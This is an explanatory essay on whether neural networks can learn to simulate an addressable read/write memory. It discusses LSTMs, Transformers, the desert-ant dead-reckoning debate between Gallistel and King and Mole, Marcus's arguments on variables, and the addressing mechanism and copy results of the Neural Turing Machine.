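# Whether neural networks can learn to simulate a read/write memory, or must have one built in

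## What a read/write memory is, and what learning one would mean

A read/write memory lets a computer store a value in a known place, keep it there unchanged, replace it, and fetch it later. In a digital computer, a processor does the arithmetic and comparisons, and a separate memory holds the values it works on. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current language models, instead consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and training on examples sets the strength of the connections between them. Engineers can attach a computer-style memory to such a network, as Graves, Wayne and Danihelka did in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014). Whether an ordinary network can learn, through training alone, to behave as if it had one is a separate question. It matters to cognitive science as well as engineering, because some theorists hold that thought requires a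 memory of this kind and that neural networks lack one.

### Values, addresses and overwriting

Take a program of four lines:

```
x = 3
y = x
x = 7
print y
```

It prints 3. The computer sets aside one place for x and one for y, and their contents change like this:

| After line | Place for x | Place for y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | empty |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |

Line 3 overwrites the 3 stored for x with 7 and leaves the place for y unchanged. To do this, the processor needs an address for each place, a label that leads to the place regardless of its contents. A system that kept the values without addresses would end up holding a 3 and a 7 with no way to tell which belongs to y. A subtler mistake would be to record on line 2 that y is "whatever x is" and look x up only at the end, in which case the system would print 7. Real computers do sometimes store the address of a value instead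 of the value itself. This technique is called indirect addressing, and Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Representation*, treats it as one of the main things that addresses make possible. But the processor has to distinguish a stored address from a stored value.

Variable binding links a name, such as y, to a value, such as 3, so that one rule can work for any value. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) contrasts two rules for copying. "Map a to a and b to b" mentions particular inputs, while "map any input to itself" does not, even if a and b are the only inputs the system ever receives.

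A processor can find a stored item by its position, whatever the content, which is called location-based addressing. In content-based addressing, the processor supplies a cue, perhaps a rough version of the item, and gets back the stored item most like it. Graves and colleagues point out that a multiplication procedure needs location-based addressing, because it has to find x and y whatever their values are. Strictly, content-based addressing can do the same job, because an item can include a note of its own location.

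Eliashberg (2009) defines the whole device exactly in *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set*. The memory has a set of addresses, a set of data symbols (plus a blank), and a state, which lists the symbol now at each address. At every step it receives an address and a symbol. If the symbol is not blank, the memory stores it at that address and also outputs it. If the symbol is blank, the memory outputs whatever the address holds and changes nothing. Eliashberg gives an example with two addresses, 1 and 2, and two symbols, a and b. After a is written to both addresses and then b to both, reading address 1 gives b. After a is written to address 1 again, reading it gives a. Both reads have the same input, "address 1, blank", but different correct outputs.

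A memory is awkward to learn from examples because the output of a read depends on the latest write to the same address, so the learner has to carry something forward from the write to the read. Writes are easier to learn, since writing the symbol a to address 1 always outputs a, a regularity like any other. Memorizing a response for every possible state of the memory works only for toy cases. Eliashberg's larger example is a chess player who follows a game on an imaginary board, which takes 64 addresses and 13 symbols. Those 64 addresses can hold any position, but a table with one entry for each way of filling the board would need about 10<sup>71</sup> entries.

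### Where a neural network keeps information

A network stores its most durable information in its weights, the numbers that give the strength of each connection. Training usually sets them by gradient descent, a procedure that compares the network's output with the right one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. They can hold the general rule that "x = 7" gives x a new value, but not the fact that x is 7 in the current program, because the network has to use the same weights for the next program too. It has to hold that fact in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing one input.

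In a recurrent network, which takes its input one step at a time, those numbers form a hidden state, a vector (a list of numbers) that the network passes from each step to the next. Anything the network will need later must be in this state. An ordinary recurrent network recomputes the state at every step, so a value survives only if the weights reproduce it. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explained why such weights are hard to learn. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, each step multiplies the signal by some factor, and over a long delay the signal either explodes or shrinks to almost nothing.

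Their remedy was a new kind of recurrent network, the Long Short-Term Memory or LSTM, which contains memory cells. A cell feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1, so its content stays put unless the network adds something to it. Graves and colleagues give the idea in one line:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + g \cdot i(t)$$

Here *x* is the cell's content, *i* the incoming signal, and *g* a gate, a number the network computes from the context. Almost none of the signal enters the cell when *g* is near 0, and almost all of it does when *g* is near 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used a second gate to control when the content reaches the rest of the network, and their networks learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. The 1997 cell had no direct way to clear itself. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins found that on long, unbroken input its content could grow until the network broke down, so they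 added a "forget gate" that lets the cell learn when to reset itself.

The LSTM has built-in cells that hold values, and gates that control when a value is written, read and, in the later version, erased. It has no addresses, so no operation takes the name "x" and looks up where its value is stored. For one cell to store x and another to store y, training has to set the gates to keep them separate.

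The Transformer, the design behind current language models, does not squeeze the past into one state. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a separate vector for each token's position, and updates the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back in. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), the vector at position *t* changes from one layer to the next as

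$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

where the last term comes from a small network that works on one position at a time, and the middle term comes from attention, the only part that moves information between positions. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, what one layer puts there remains until another layer actively removes it. Different layers can also use different directions within the vector, so that one addition need not disturb another. Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory for this reason, and they saw hints that some components do a sort of memory management, clearing out what earlier ones had put there.

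In attention, each position computes a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted sum of the values to that position's vector. This is content-based addressing, although the vectors can also carry information about position. On the four-line program, an early layer of a Transformer could copy the 3 from line 1 to the position on line 2 where y gets its value. A later layer could then match the y on line 4 with the y on line 2 and copy the 3 to line 4.

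This differs from a computer's memory because, in the usual kind of language model, a position can read from itself and earlier positions but can add only to its own vector, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains. Line 3 therefore cannot erase the 3 on line 1. Both assignments to x remain available, and a later position that reads x has to prefer the more recent one. From outside, this can look just like overwriting, but the process inside is closer to searching a record for its latest entry.

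A language model can also store information in the text it produces. It generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its later input, so it can write down a result and consult it later. How much this helps depends on the task. In a sequence-to-sequence task, such as reversing "a b c" into "c b a", the model maps one string to another, usually one symbol at a time, and can return to the input before producing each symbol. In a classification task, such as deciding whether a string reads the same backwards, the model outputs a single label, so all the intermediate work has to happen inside the network.

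### Three things to learn

A memory system can be divided into a store, which holds the values; operations, which read and write them; and a procedure, which determines what to write, where and when. In the program above, the store is the pair of places, the operations are "put this value at that address" and "fetch what is at that address", and the procedure is the rule that "y = x" means fetching the value at x and then writing it to y. A claim that a network "learned a memory" could be about any of these.

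Graves and colleagues supplied the store and the read and write operations. Their network, called a controller because it issues those operations to a separate memory, had to learn the procedure for using them. A Transformer starts with less. It has vectors and a general way to move information between them, called attention, but no part of a vector is reserved for a variable's value, and nothing in the design looks up a value by variable name. Training would have to turn attention into such a lookup and also find the rule for when to use it. A plain recurrent network may not even start with a store, because its state changes at every step and training must first produce patterns of activity that stay stable. These distinctions aren't sharp, since every network has some numbers that can carry information forward, and it is debatable how far those already amount to a store.

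Proofs that recurrent networks can carry out any computation show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They therefore do not settle whether a network can learn to simulate a read/write memory.

Researchers use the word "implement" differently. In *Concept of E-machine*, Eliashberg distinguishes the question of how neurons can "implement" a read/write memory, which Eliashberg calls trivial, from the question of how a brain can "learn to simulate" such a memory when it encounters one in the outside world, which Eliashberg calls critically important. Other researchers use "implement" for what a network has learned by itself. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a Transformer on short programs and concluded that such models can learn to "implement" variable binding without built-in support for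 it. In Eliashberg's terms, that would be learning to simulate. In what follows, a designer *implements* a memory by building the store and its read and write operations into the system. A network *simulates* a memory when training alone leads it to behave as if it kept and used such a store.

Eliashberg also claimed that traditional networks cannot learn to do the second thing, and the 2009 paper backs the claim with two theorems. The first concerns a learner whose output depends only on the last *m* inputs. Suppose the symbol a is written to address 1, the next *m* − 1 steps write to address 2, and address 1 is then read. The learner's answer cannot depend on the first write, so it would be the same if that write had been b, and it must be wrong in one of the two cases. The second theorem concerns a learner that loses the order of its inputs. Such a learner cannot tell "a, then b" from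 "b, then a" at the same address, although the correct readings differ. Both proofs are sound, but they do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the conclusion holds for every system that learns by gradient descent, even for a memory with two addresses and two symbols. An LSTM learns by gradient descent, keeps the order of its inputs, and has no fixed window when it runs, even if every training example was short. The theorems do give a good idea of where to look for failures.

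### Why a right answer is not enough, and how to test further

A network that prints 3 for the four-line program may have tracked both variables, or it may have learned to print the first number it sees. Such a shortcut gives right answers on some of the data without the computation the task was meant to require. Partway through training, the Transformer that Wu and colleagues studied got 56% of its answers right, against about 12% for near-random guessing, largely by giving the number on the first or second line of the program. Many of the answers happened to be there because of how the researchers generated the programs.

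Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out that a model's success at a task described by a rule doesn't by itself show that the model has learned the rule. That conclusion follows only if the model would have failed without the rule, and experimenters rarely know that. The group doubted in 2022 that tests of inputs and outputs alone could ever fully settle the question. That seems right, but a model using a particular shortcut should behave in particular ways, so well-chosen tests can rule out shortcuts one at a time. Four kinds of test are the main ways to do this.

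The most common test uses inputs longer than those in training. If a network trained on strings of up to 20 symbols still succeeds on strings of 100, which researchers call length generalization, it has not merely memorized cases or relied on a window as long as its training examples. Eliashberg's first theorem explains why such a window would fail. A network could still pass by using a shortcut that ignores length, such as "print the first number", which works as well on a thousand lines as on four. Failure is also ambiguous, because a network with a sound procedure may run out of storage or mishandle positions it never encountered in training.

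Another test is to train the network on some letters and test it on others. A rule that merely lists the training letters will fail. But a network represents each letter as a vector, and Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues explain that the vectors for new letters may resemble those for old ones. In their toy example, two letters have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0). A network that has learned from one letter to compare vectors number by number can then recognize a repetition of the other without having anything like a variable. The "new" letters may also have appeared many times in a model's earlier general training. If a symbol really is new, the network has no trained vector for it, and a failure may show only that it lacks one.

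Overwriting is a more direct test of memory. The experimenter assigns a value to x, assigns another, and checks that the network gives the latest one, ideally with other assignments in between and some questions about variables that did not change. Eliashberg's second theorem shows that a learner that ignores order must fail this test. But a network can pass without overwriting anything, by keeping a record of every assignment and searching it for the latest one to x, a method that suits a Transformer's design. For short programs the two methods give the same answers, but they need different amounts of storage. A memory that overwrites needs only two locations for two variables, however long the program runs, while the record grows with every write.

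The last test is an intervention, in which researchers replace part of a network's internal activity and watch the output. With the four-line program, they could run the network again on a copy that begins with "x = 5", take the vector from one position at one layer, and put it in the same place in the original run. If the output changes from 3 to 5, that vector was carrying the value that the answer depended on. None of the other tests can give this kind of causal evidence. The result still covers only the inputs that the researchers tried, and a network may use a different method for other programs. It also doesn't show that the network uses the variable's name as an address. To show that, researchers have to alter the part of the vector that marks the name, leave the value alone, and see whether the lookup returns the wrong value. Interventions are easier when the store lies outside the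 network, in a memory matrix or in written text, because researchers can read and change its contents directly.

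## The desert ant and the argument that neural networks lack such a memory

Gallistel and King (2009), in *Memory and the Computational Brain*, give the most extended version of the argument that neural networks lack a read/write memory. They write about brains, and propose that neuroscientists should treat an addressable read/write memory as one of the foundations of their subject. But they are arguing against connectionism, which explains thought with networks of simple units whose connections change with experience, so their argument also bears on artificial networks. Much of it is based on how desert ants find their way home.

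### How the ant gets home

*Cataglyphis* ants forage alone in the Tunisian desert. Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Memory*, shows the track of one that left its nest, ran north-west for several metres, and circled until it found a dead scorpion. It bit off a piece and headed home. To find out whether landmarks guide the ants, experimenters caught some just as they set off for home and released them on unfamiliar ground. The ants ran the course that would have taken them home from the place of capture. They stopped and began to search a metre or two past the point where the nest should have been, so they evidently knew both the direction and the distance home.

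Navigators' name for the method is dead reckoning. The ant keeps a running total of its movements and adds each new one to it:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} + d$$

Here *p* is the ant's position relative to the nest and *d* is its latest movement, each with an east-west and a north-south part. Suppose an ant walks 40 metres east, 30 north and 10 west. The total, *p*, goes from (40, 0) to (40, 30) to (30, 30), so the nest is about 42 metres away to the south-west. The ant must remember this total but can forget the separate legs of the journey. The total has to stay the same while the ant rests. Gallistel points out that if it shrank with time, the ant's brain would represent the ant as getting closer to home while sitting still.

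Some of these journeys last more than an hour and cover more than 1,200 metres. In *The physical basis of memory*, Gallistel (2020) estimates that the ant takes about a million steps per kilometre, each of which changes the total. When the ant finds food, it also copies its current position to another place in memory so that it can return to the food, and reverses the position to get its course home. This copying looks much like the line "y = x" in the four-line program.

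### Gallistel and King's argument

Put together with Gallistel's shorter accounts, the book's argument runs as follows.

1. Animals act on facts about the world that they picked up at different times. The ant's course home depends on every leg of its outward path.
2. No sense organ reports such a fact. The brain has to compute it by combining new information with old.
3. The old information therefore has to wait in a form that a later computation can use. Nerve signals carry information from place to place and then die away. Gallistel uses the word "symbol" for whatever carries it forward in time.
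4. A brain cannot have a ready-made circuit for every combination of facts it might ever need. The same procedure has to work on whatever values the memory holds, so it needs addresses at which to find them.
5. A computer does all this with a read/write memory and a separate processor.
6. Neural networks, as connectionists and most neuroscientists describe them, can keep information only in the strengths of their connections or in activity that circulates round loops of neurons. Later computations cannot read the connection strengths, and the loops are inaccurate and expensive.
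7. A network's internal state is also entangled, so that no part of it is a memory and no other part a processor.
8. The brain must therefore contain a memory mechanism that neuroscientists have not yet found, probably in molecules inside the neurons.

Gallistel illustrates the need for addresses with the western scrub jay, which hides food in more than 30,000 places and can apparently set a course from any one of them to any other. Gallistel estimates that there are around ten billion possible courses. The square of 30,000 is only 900 million, but that is still far too many for each course to have its own circuit.

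The case against connection strengths as a memory has two parts. First, the strength of a connection depends on many things, including how often two events occurred together and how close in time they were, and none of these can be recovered from a single number. Second, even if a strength did stand for one fact, such as a distance, the receiving neuron could not read it, because the neuron receives only the incoming signal multiplied by the strength. If the product is 12, the strength could be 3 and the signal 4, or the strength 2 and the signal 6.

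This argument seems weaker than Gallistel makes it sound. If a network always sends a signal of 1 to read a connection, the output is the connection's strength. Gallistel accepts that a receiver with independent information about the signal could recover the strength, and denies only that the known wiring of the nervous system provides that information. This claim about anatomy doesn't limit artificial networks, which engineers can wire however they like.

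Loops have a different problem. A loop can hold a number as the size of a circulating signal, but every trip multiplies the signal by a factor called the loop's gain. Gallistel and King suppose ten trips a second. After ten seconds, a gain of 0.99 leaves 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, of the original number, while a gain of 1.01 multiplies it by 2.7. An ant that walks for an hour needs its total to survive 36,000 trips. To keep the total within 1%, the gain must be within about three parts in ten million of 1. In *Model for a robust neural integrator*, Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues name this need for fine tuning of feedback connections as the main obstacle to the usual explanation of how the brain keeps track of the eyes' position.

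This difficulty mostly disappears in software, as in the LSTM's memory cells, because a gain set to 1 stays exactly 1. It remains only for networks that have to learn the right gain.

The claim about entanglement applies most directly to artificial networks. As Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues describe it, the information in one part of a network depends on many other parts, possibly all of them, so any change has effects throughout, whereas a write to x has to leave y unchanged. They reply that theory alone cannot rule out a separate memory and processor emerging inside a trained network. It is also easy to design a network in which some parts change independently of others, so networks need not be entangled, though training may well usually make them so.

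### The model that Gallistel and King attacked

Gallistel and King devote much of their chapter on dead reckoning to a 1997 model by Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton, which they take to represent a large class of models. In this model, the neurons in an array stand for places. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits all the others, so activity gathers in a single cluster, whose position in the array marks where the animal is.

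Mole's *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* (2014) reviews Gallistel and King's objections to Samsonovich and McNaughton's network. One is its size. The main array has 45,000 neurons and more than two billion connections, and it is only one of seven, whereas an ant has some hundreds of thousands of neurons in all. Another is that an array has edges, so Samsonovich and McNaughton joined the opposite sides, which amounts to assuming that the animal lives on the surface of a doughnut. They also left out the timing of the inhibitory signals that should keep the activity in one cluster. Instead, they simply imposed a cap on total activity, and Gallistel and King comment that there is "a god outside the machine". Samsonovich and McNaughton did not say whether their network copes with noise, and it relies on loops, which cause problems with gain.

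Gallistel has since added that networks of this kind do arithmetic by look-up table. Each pair of quantities to combine needs its own table of tens of thousands of neurons, because different neurons handle each combination of values. Gallistel and King count all this against doing without a read/write memory, and conclude that "the price is too high".

Most of these are good objections to the Samsonovich and McNaughton model. They are good objections to neural networks in general only if the model is representative enough, and Mole, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, argues that it is not.

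### Mole's reply

Mole's counterexample is a 2008 model of the ant by Ulysses Bernardet, Sergi Bermúdez i Badia and Paul Verschure, which has no map. Thirty-six neurons represent compass headings, one for every 10 degrees, and the one nearest to the ant's current heading is active. Another neuron's activity represents the ant's speed. A second group of 36 neurons combines the two, so that the neuron for the current heading fires at a rate proportional to the speed. The number of times it fires therefore measures how far the ant has walked in that direction.

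Each of these 36 neurons connects to its own column of 100 memory cells. Whenever the neuron fires, each cell in the column has a 5% chance of switching on, and a cell that switches on stays on. To read the memory, the network counts the active cells in each column and passes the 36 counts to 36 direction cells. Each direction cell responds most strongly to the column for its own heading, less to the neighbouring columns, and negatively to those on the opposite side. The most active direction cell gives the direction of the whole journey, and the opposite direction leads home.

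Bernardet and colleagues ran the model on the recorded paths of real ants. Its errors were around 20 degrees, comparable to the ants' own. It uses 5,151 neurons, and because it has no map, it has no map edges to handle. Only a few signals have to arrive together at any point. Bernardet's group did not report a test with noise, and Mole can only give reasons for optimism that the model would tolerate it. The model already tolerates some imprecision, since its memory cells switch on at random and the weights on its direction cells follow a rough bell curve instead of a more exact cosine.

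Bernardet's memory cells hold information by continuing to fire. Real neurons do this for tens of seconds at most, but an ant can be out for tens of minutes. Mole admits that this is a problem and proposes passing the pattern of active cells to loops of neurons before it fades. These loops would not need a gain of 1, because each has to remember only whether a cell is on or off. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 1 whenever its input is above 0.5. If the loop returns only 0.9 of the signal, the input is still above 0.5, so the neuron fires at full strength again and the loss doesn't build up over repeated trips.

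Mole did not simulate this extension, but the reasoning is sound and answers the objection about gain. The objection about energy remains, because the loops have to keep firing for as long as the ant is out. Gallistel lists the Bernardet model among those that depend on sustained firing, and argues that such a mechanism could neither get enough energy nor shed enough heat to store large amounts of information in a small space. But an ant needs to store only one total for its journey home, so this objection is weaker for the ant than for a jay that remembers 30,000 caches.

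### How a column fills

Mole writes that the number of active cells in a column is proportional to the distance walked in that direction. This is true only while the column is nearly empty. The first firing switches on 5 of the 100 cells on average. The second can affect only the 95 that are still off, so it adds 4.75. After *n* firings the expected number is

$$100 \times (1 - 0.95^n)$$

| Firings | Cells on, on average | Cells on if the count were proportional |
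|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 23 | 25 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 64 | 100 |
| 50 | 92 | 250 |
| 100 | 99 | 500 |

If an ant walks far enough north to cause 10 firings and then far enough east to cause 20, its true bearing from the nest is 63 degrees. The columns hold about 40 and 64 cells, which gives 58 degrees, a small error. After 100 firings north and 200 east, the true bearing is the same, but both columns are full and the network gives 45 degrees. The error is worse when the ant doubles back. After 200 firings north and 100 south, it is still a long way north of its nest, but the two full columns cancel almost exactly, so the network has practically lost the direction home.

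Mole suggests longer columns for longer journeys. Length alone does not help much, because if each cell has a 5% chance of switching on per firing, a column of 1,000 cells fills at the same rate as one of 100. The chance has to be lower as well. At 0.5%, a column of 1,000 cells would be about 39% full after 100 firings.

Each column works as an address for one direction. The network writes to a column by switching on cells, and a separate part of the network reads the result. But nothing in Mole's description switches a cell off, so the network cannot overwrite a value. When the ant turns back south, the northern column stays as it was and the southern one starts to fill, so the store has to grow with the length of the walk even if the ant ends up where it started. The network also cannot copy its total to a second place when the ant finds food. It holds one running total, which is enough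 to get the ant home but falls short of the addressable memory that Gallistel and King want.

Mole is inclined to believe that something like Gallistel's main claim holds for more sophisticated thought, and calls the Bernardet network a partial vindication of the idea that dead reckoning needs a read/write memory. The network refutes only the further claim that familiar neural parts could not supply one. It doesn't help answer whether networks can learn such a memory, because Bernardet and colleagues designed the columns, the persistent cells and the decoding weights themselves. They implemented a memory, so their success is no evidence that training could have led a network to simulate one.

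### What counts as a neural network

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini makes a more general objection. He agrees that dead reckoning requires a read/write memory, though not necessarily a digital one, but he argues that neural networks can have one. Gallistel and King grant that circulating activity could serve as a short-term memory and connection strengths as a long-term one. Piccinini finds their reasons for considering this inadequate unconvincing, and says they then proceed as though they had never granted it.

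Gallistel could reply that a possible memory may still be inadequate, and that these two are inadequate because of the problems with gain, energy and reading out connection strengths. In his own work he gives a further answer, about connections that have only two states, on and off, and store distances in binary code as a computer does. He accepts that this arrangement might work, but says it would mean revising the accepted picture of the nervous system to make room for reading and writing.

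Given that concession, much of the disagreement is about what counts as a neural network. Piccinini counts digital computers as a very specialized kind, which makes the claim that networks lack a read/write memory false. The claim is much more plausible if the term covers only networks that learn by gradual changes to their connections and have no special structure for storage. But it then doesn't apply to many of the networks engineers build, such as the LSTM or Graves and colleagues' Neural Turing Machine.

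### Later evidence from brains

Gallistel still argues that brains store numbers in molecules. *The Coding Question* (2017) named this the cell-intrinsic memory hypothesis, in which experience writes quantities into molecules in a neuron and incoming signals read them. The evidence Gallistel cites comes mainly from three laboratories. One found signs that single cells in a ferret's cerebellum time a learned blink. The other two, working with sea slugs and mice, reported that a learned response persisted after the changes in the connections between neurons had disappeared. These results count against the view that memories consist only of connection strengths, but they do not show that the molecules encode numbers.

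The 2020 paper also estimates the energy required. Sending one nerve impulse uses about 100 million molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. Two strings of a molecule like RNA, with 21 bits in each, could hold the ant's position, and Gallistel estimates that they would require fewer than 100 ATP molecules. This appears to cover writing the position only once. Rewriting both strings at each of a million paces would use some 20 million, still fewer than a single impulse uses.

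Speed is the harder problem. By Gallistel's figures, cells assemble such strings at 10 to 100 units a second, so a new 11-unit string takes at least a tenth of a second. An ant that covers a kilometre in an hour takes about 30 paces in a tenth of a second, so the cell would have to alter the strings piecemeal or count paces in batches. Gallistel still argued for molecules like RNA in a January 2022 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a 2026 review, describes the proposed read-write mechanism as a key theoretical advantage of the molecular view, but concludes that the view as a whole still needs substantial validation.

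In the experiments that Gallistel relies on, the jays learned to look for worms they had hidden recently and ignore those that would have rotted by then, which requires remembering what they hid, where, and how long ago. Brea, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering the "when"*, designed networks that store all of this in connection strengths. The connections change when the bird hides the food. Later a cue, such as the sight of the place, reactivates them and brings back a pattern of activity that includes the age of the memory.

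Some of these networks store a fixed time stamp and others a code that changes as the memory ages. To keep new events from interfering with recall, a network can switch between storing and retrieving modes, or use separate pathways for the two. The simulated birds could learn rules about which caches to visit. This is strong evidence against the view that connection strengths cannot carry readable facts. As with the Bernardet model, however, the researchers chose the codes and the rule for changing the connections, and the birds had to learn only how to act on their memories.

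### The older arguments about structure and variables

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had challenged connectionism in 1988 on different grounds. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", a kind of regularity they called systematicity. This is easy to explain if the mind is a classical machine, meaning one that applies rules to stored symbols. Such a machine has one place for the person who sees and another for the person who is seen, and the same rule works whichever name fills each place. A network that only associates inputs with outputs could learn one sentence and not the other.

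Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks without such structure cannot explain why thought is systematic, and that networks with it merely implement a classical machine. In the second case, connectionism would be a theory of the hardware on which psychology runs.

David Chalmers objected in 1993 that an argument against all neural networks would also rule out networks that implement a classical machine, which Fodor and Pylyshyn accept as possible. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues report that the debate has never reached a consensus. They have since suggested that a Transformer might be only the processor of a classical machine, with the text outside it as the memory.

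The Bernardet model falls on the implementing side of the dilemma. This would not trouble Gallistel and King, who want to know how brains implement such a memory. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's "implement" covers both networks that engineers wired up and networks that acquired their structure in training, and it seems wrong to say that the second kind "merely" implements a classical structure. If training alone led a network to keep the parts of a sentence in separate places and apply one rule to them, that would explain where the classical structure came from, which classical theories usually take for granted.

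The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked what training can do, most fully in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He focused on variables, and tested a very simple rule, "the output is the same as the input". He considered a network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit of a binary number, trained to copy four-digit numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. People who see such examples and are then given 1111 usually answer 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110.

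The reason lies in how gradient descent adjusts a connection. For each example, the change is

$$\Delta w = \eta \cdot \delta \cdot x$$

where *η* is a small constant, *δ* measures the error at the receiving end, and *x* is the activity at the sending end. The last input unit is 0 in every training example, so *x* is 0, and the connections leading out of that unit never change. The last output unit, meanwhile, learns always to produce 0. What the network learned about copying the other three digits is of no use here, because it is stored in other connections. More examples of the same sort would not help.

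Marcus concluded only that networks need some structure to compute with variables, not that they cannot do so. His argument bears more directly than the others on whether a network can learn to simulate a memory, because it identifies a particular place where training gets stuck. But it depends on every digit having its own connections. A network that applies the same weights to each digit in turn can learn to copy by training on the first three digits, and will then copy the fourth correctly. Transformers share their weights across positions in this way, so their designers have supplied part of the structure Marcus asked for, though far less than Bernardet's group gave their ant.

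## The Neural Turing Machine: a built-in memory whose use is learned

In 2014, Graves and two colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a neural network the kind of memory Gallistel and King wanted, one with addresses. They cite Gallistel and King for the claim that addressing must play some part in how the brain works, and remark that models in neuroscience usually leave it out. They built the memory in for practical reasons, since training may not find the weights that a recurrent network needs for a given procedure, and learning to use a supplied memory is a smaller task. They called the result a Neural Turing Machine, after Alan Turing's imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

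### A memory that gradient descent can train

A digital computer reads one address at a time, and there is nothing halfway between address 5 and address 6. This is a problem for gradient descent, which relies on slight changes to the weights producing slight changes in the error. Graves and colleagues avoided this problem by making every read and write "blurry". Each operation acts on all memory locations, usually a few much more than the rest, so training can gradually shift the emphasis from one location to another.

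The memory is a matrix with one row for each location. In all their experiments it had 128 locations of 20 numbers each. The controller is either an LSTM or a feedforward network, which has no state of its own. At each step it takes in the next input and whatever it read from memory at the previous step, and it produces an output and instructions for one or more "heads", each of which reads or writes. A head works through a weighting *w*, a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Reading returns the weighted average of the rows:

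$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

If *w* is 1 for one location and 0 for the rest, the head reads only that row, as a computer does. If two locations share the weight equally, the head gets the average of their rows, which is rarely useful.

Writing has two parts, which the designers borrowed from the gates of the LSTM. An erase vector *e*, made of numbers between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content to wipe out, and an add vector *a* supplies the new content:

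$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\, e_t] + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

Just before the third line of the four-line program, location 1 holds x's value, 3, and location 2 holds y's value, also 3. To carry out "x = 7", the head should put all its weight on location 1, with *e* = 1 and *a* = 7, and the two locations then hold 7 and 3. If the head puts 0.9 of its weight on location 1 and 0.1 on location 2, they hold 6.6 and 3.4. The value of x is then too low, and the value of y has changed when it should not have, so accurate storage depends on keeping the weightings sharp.

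### How a head finds its place

A head begins with a search by content. The controller produces a key *k*, a rough version of what it needs, and the system compares it with every row by cosine similarity *K*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(j)])}$$

The key strength *β* controls how strongly the search favors the locations most similar to the key. If two locations have similarities to the key of 1 and 0.5, the better match gets a weight of 0.62 when *β* is 1 and 0.99 when *β* is 10.

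The head does not have to use the result. A gate *g* between 0 and 1 blends it with the head's weighting from the previous step:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

When *g* is 0, the head ignores the search and starts from where it was. It can then move. The controller gives a weight *s* to each permitted shift, such as one place back, none, or one place forward, and the system applies them all in proportion, which gives a new weighting *b*:

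$$b_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i - j)$$

The locations form a ring, so a step forward from the last one leads to the first.

Shifting introduces blur. Suppose the controller means the head to stay put, but gives the three shifts weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The head started with all its weight on one location and now has 0.8 there and 0.1 on each side. If the same thing happens again, the peak falls to 0.66. To undo this, the system raises every weight to a power *γ* of at least 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

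$$w_t(i) = \frac{b_t(i)^{\gamma}}{b_t(1)^{\gamma} + b_t(2)^{\gamma} + \dots + b_t(128)^{\gamma}}$$

| | Two back | One back | Intended place | One forward | Two forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one shift | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After two shifts | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| After sharpening with *γ* = 5 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

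Without sharpening, the head's largest attention weight would fall to about 0.2 after 20 shifts and 0.09 after 100, so the head would read mostly the wrong rows.

With these parts, a head can look something up by its content, look something up and then move to a neighbouring location, or move through the memory without looking anything up, which is called location-based addressing. Content lookup could in principle do the same job, but Graves and colleagues found that building in location-based addressing was essential for some kinds of generalization.

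The designers wrote all of these formulas, and training doesn't change them. Training sets only the controller's weights, which determine the key, the gates, the shifts and the content to write at each step.

### Copying a sequence

In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and an end marker, and must then reproduce the sequence with no further input. Graves and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors. They compared Neural Turing Machines with a plain LSTM network that had about 1.35 million weights, while the Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller had about 17,000.

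The LSTM learned to copy up to 20 vectors almost perfectly, but failed soon after that. The longer the sequence, the fewer vectors it got right before going wrong. The Neural Turing Machine learned much faster, and copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 it made a few more small errors, and also output one vector twice, which pushed every later vector one place back. Most of the later vectors were therefore in the wrong position, so the result was bad by the usual scoring. One would expect this mistake from a program whose pointer slipped once, but it would be odd in a network that held the whole sequence in some other form.

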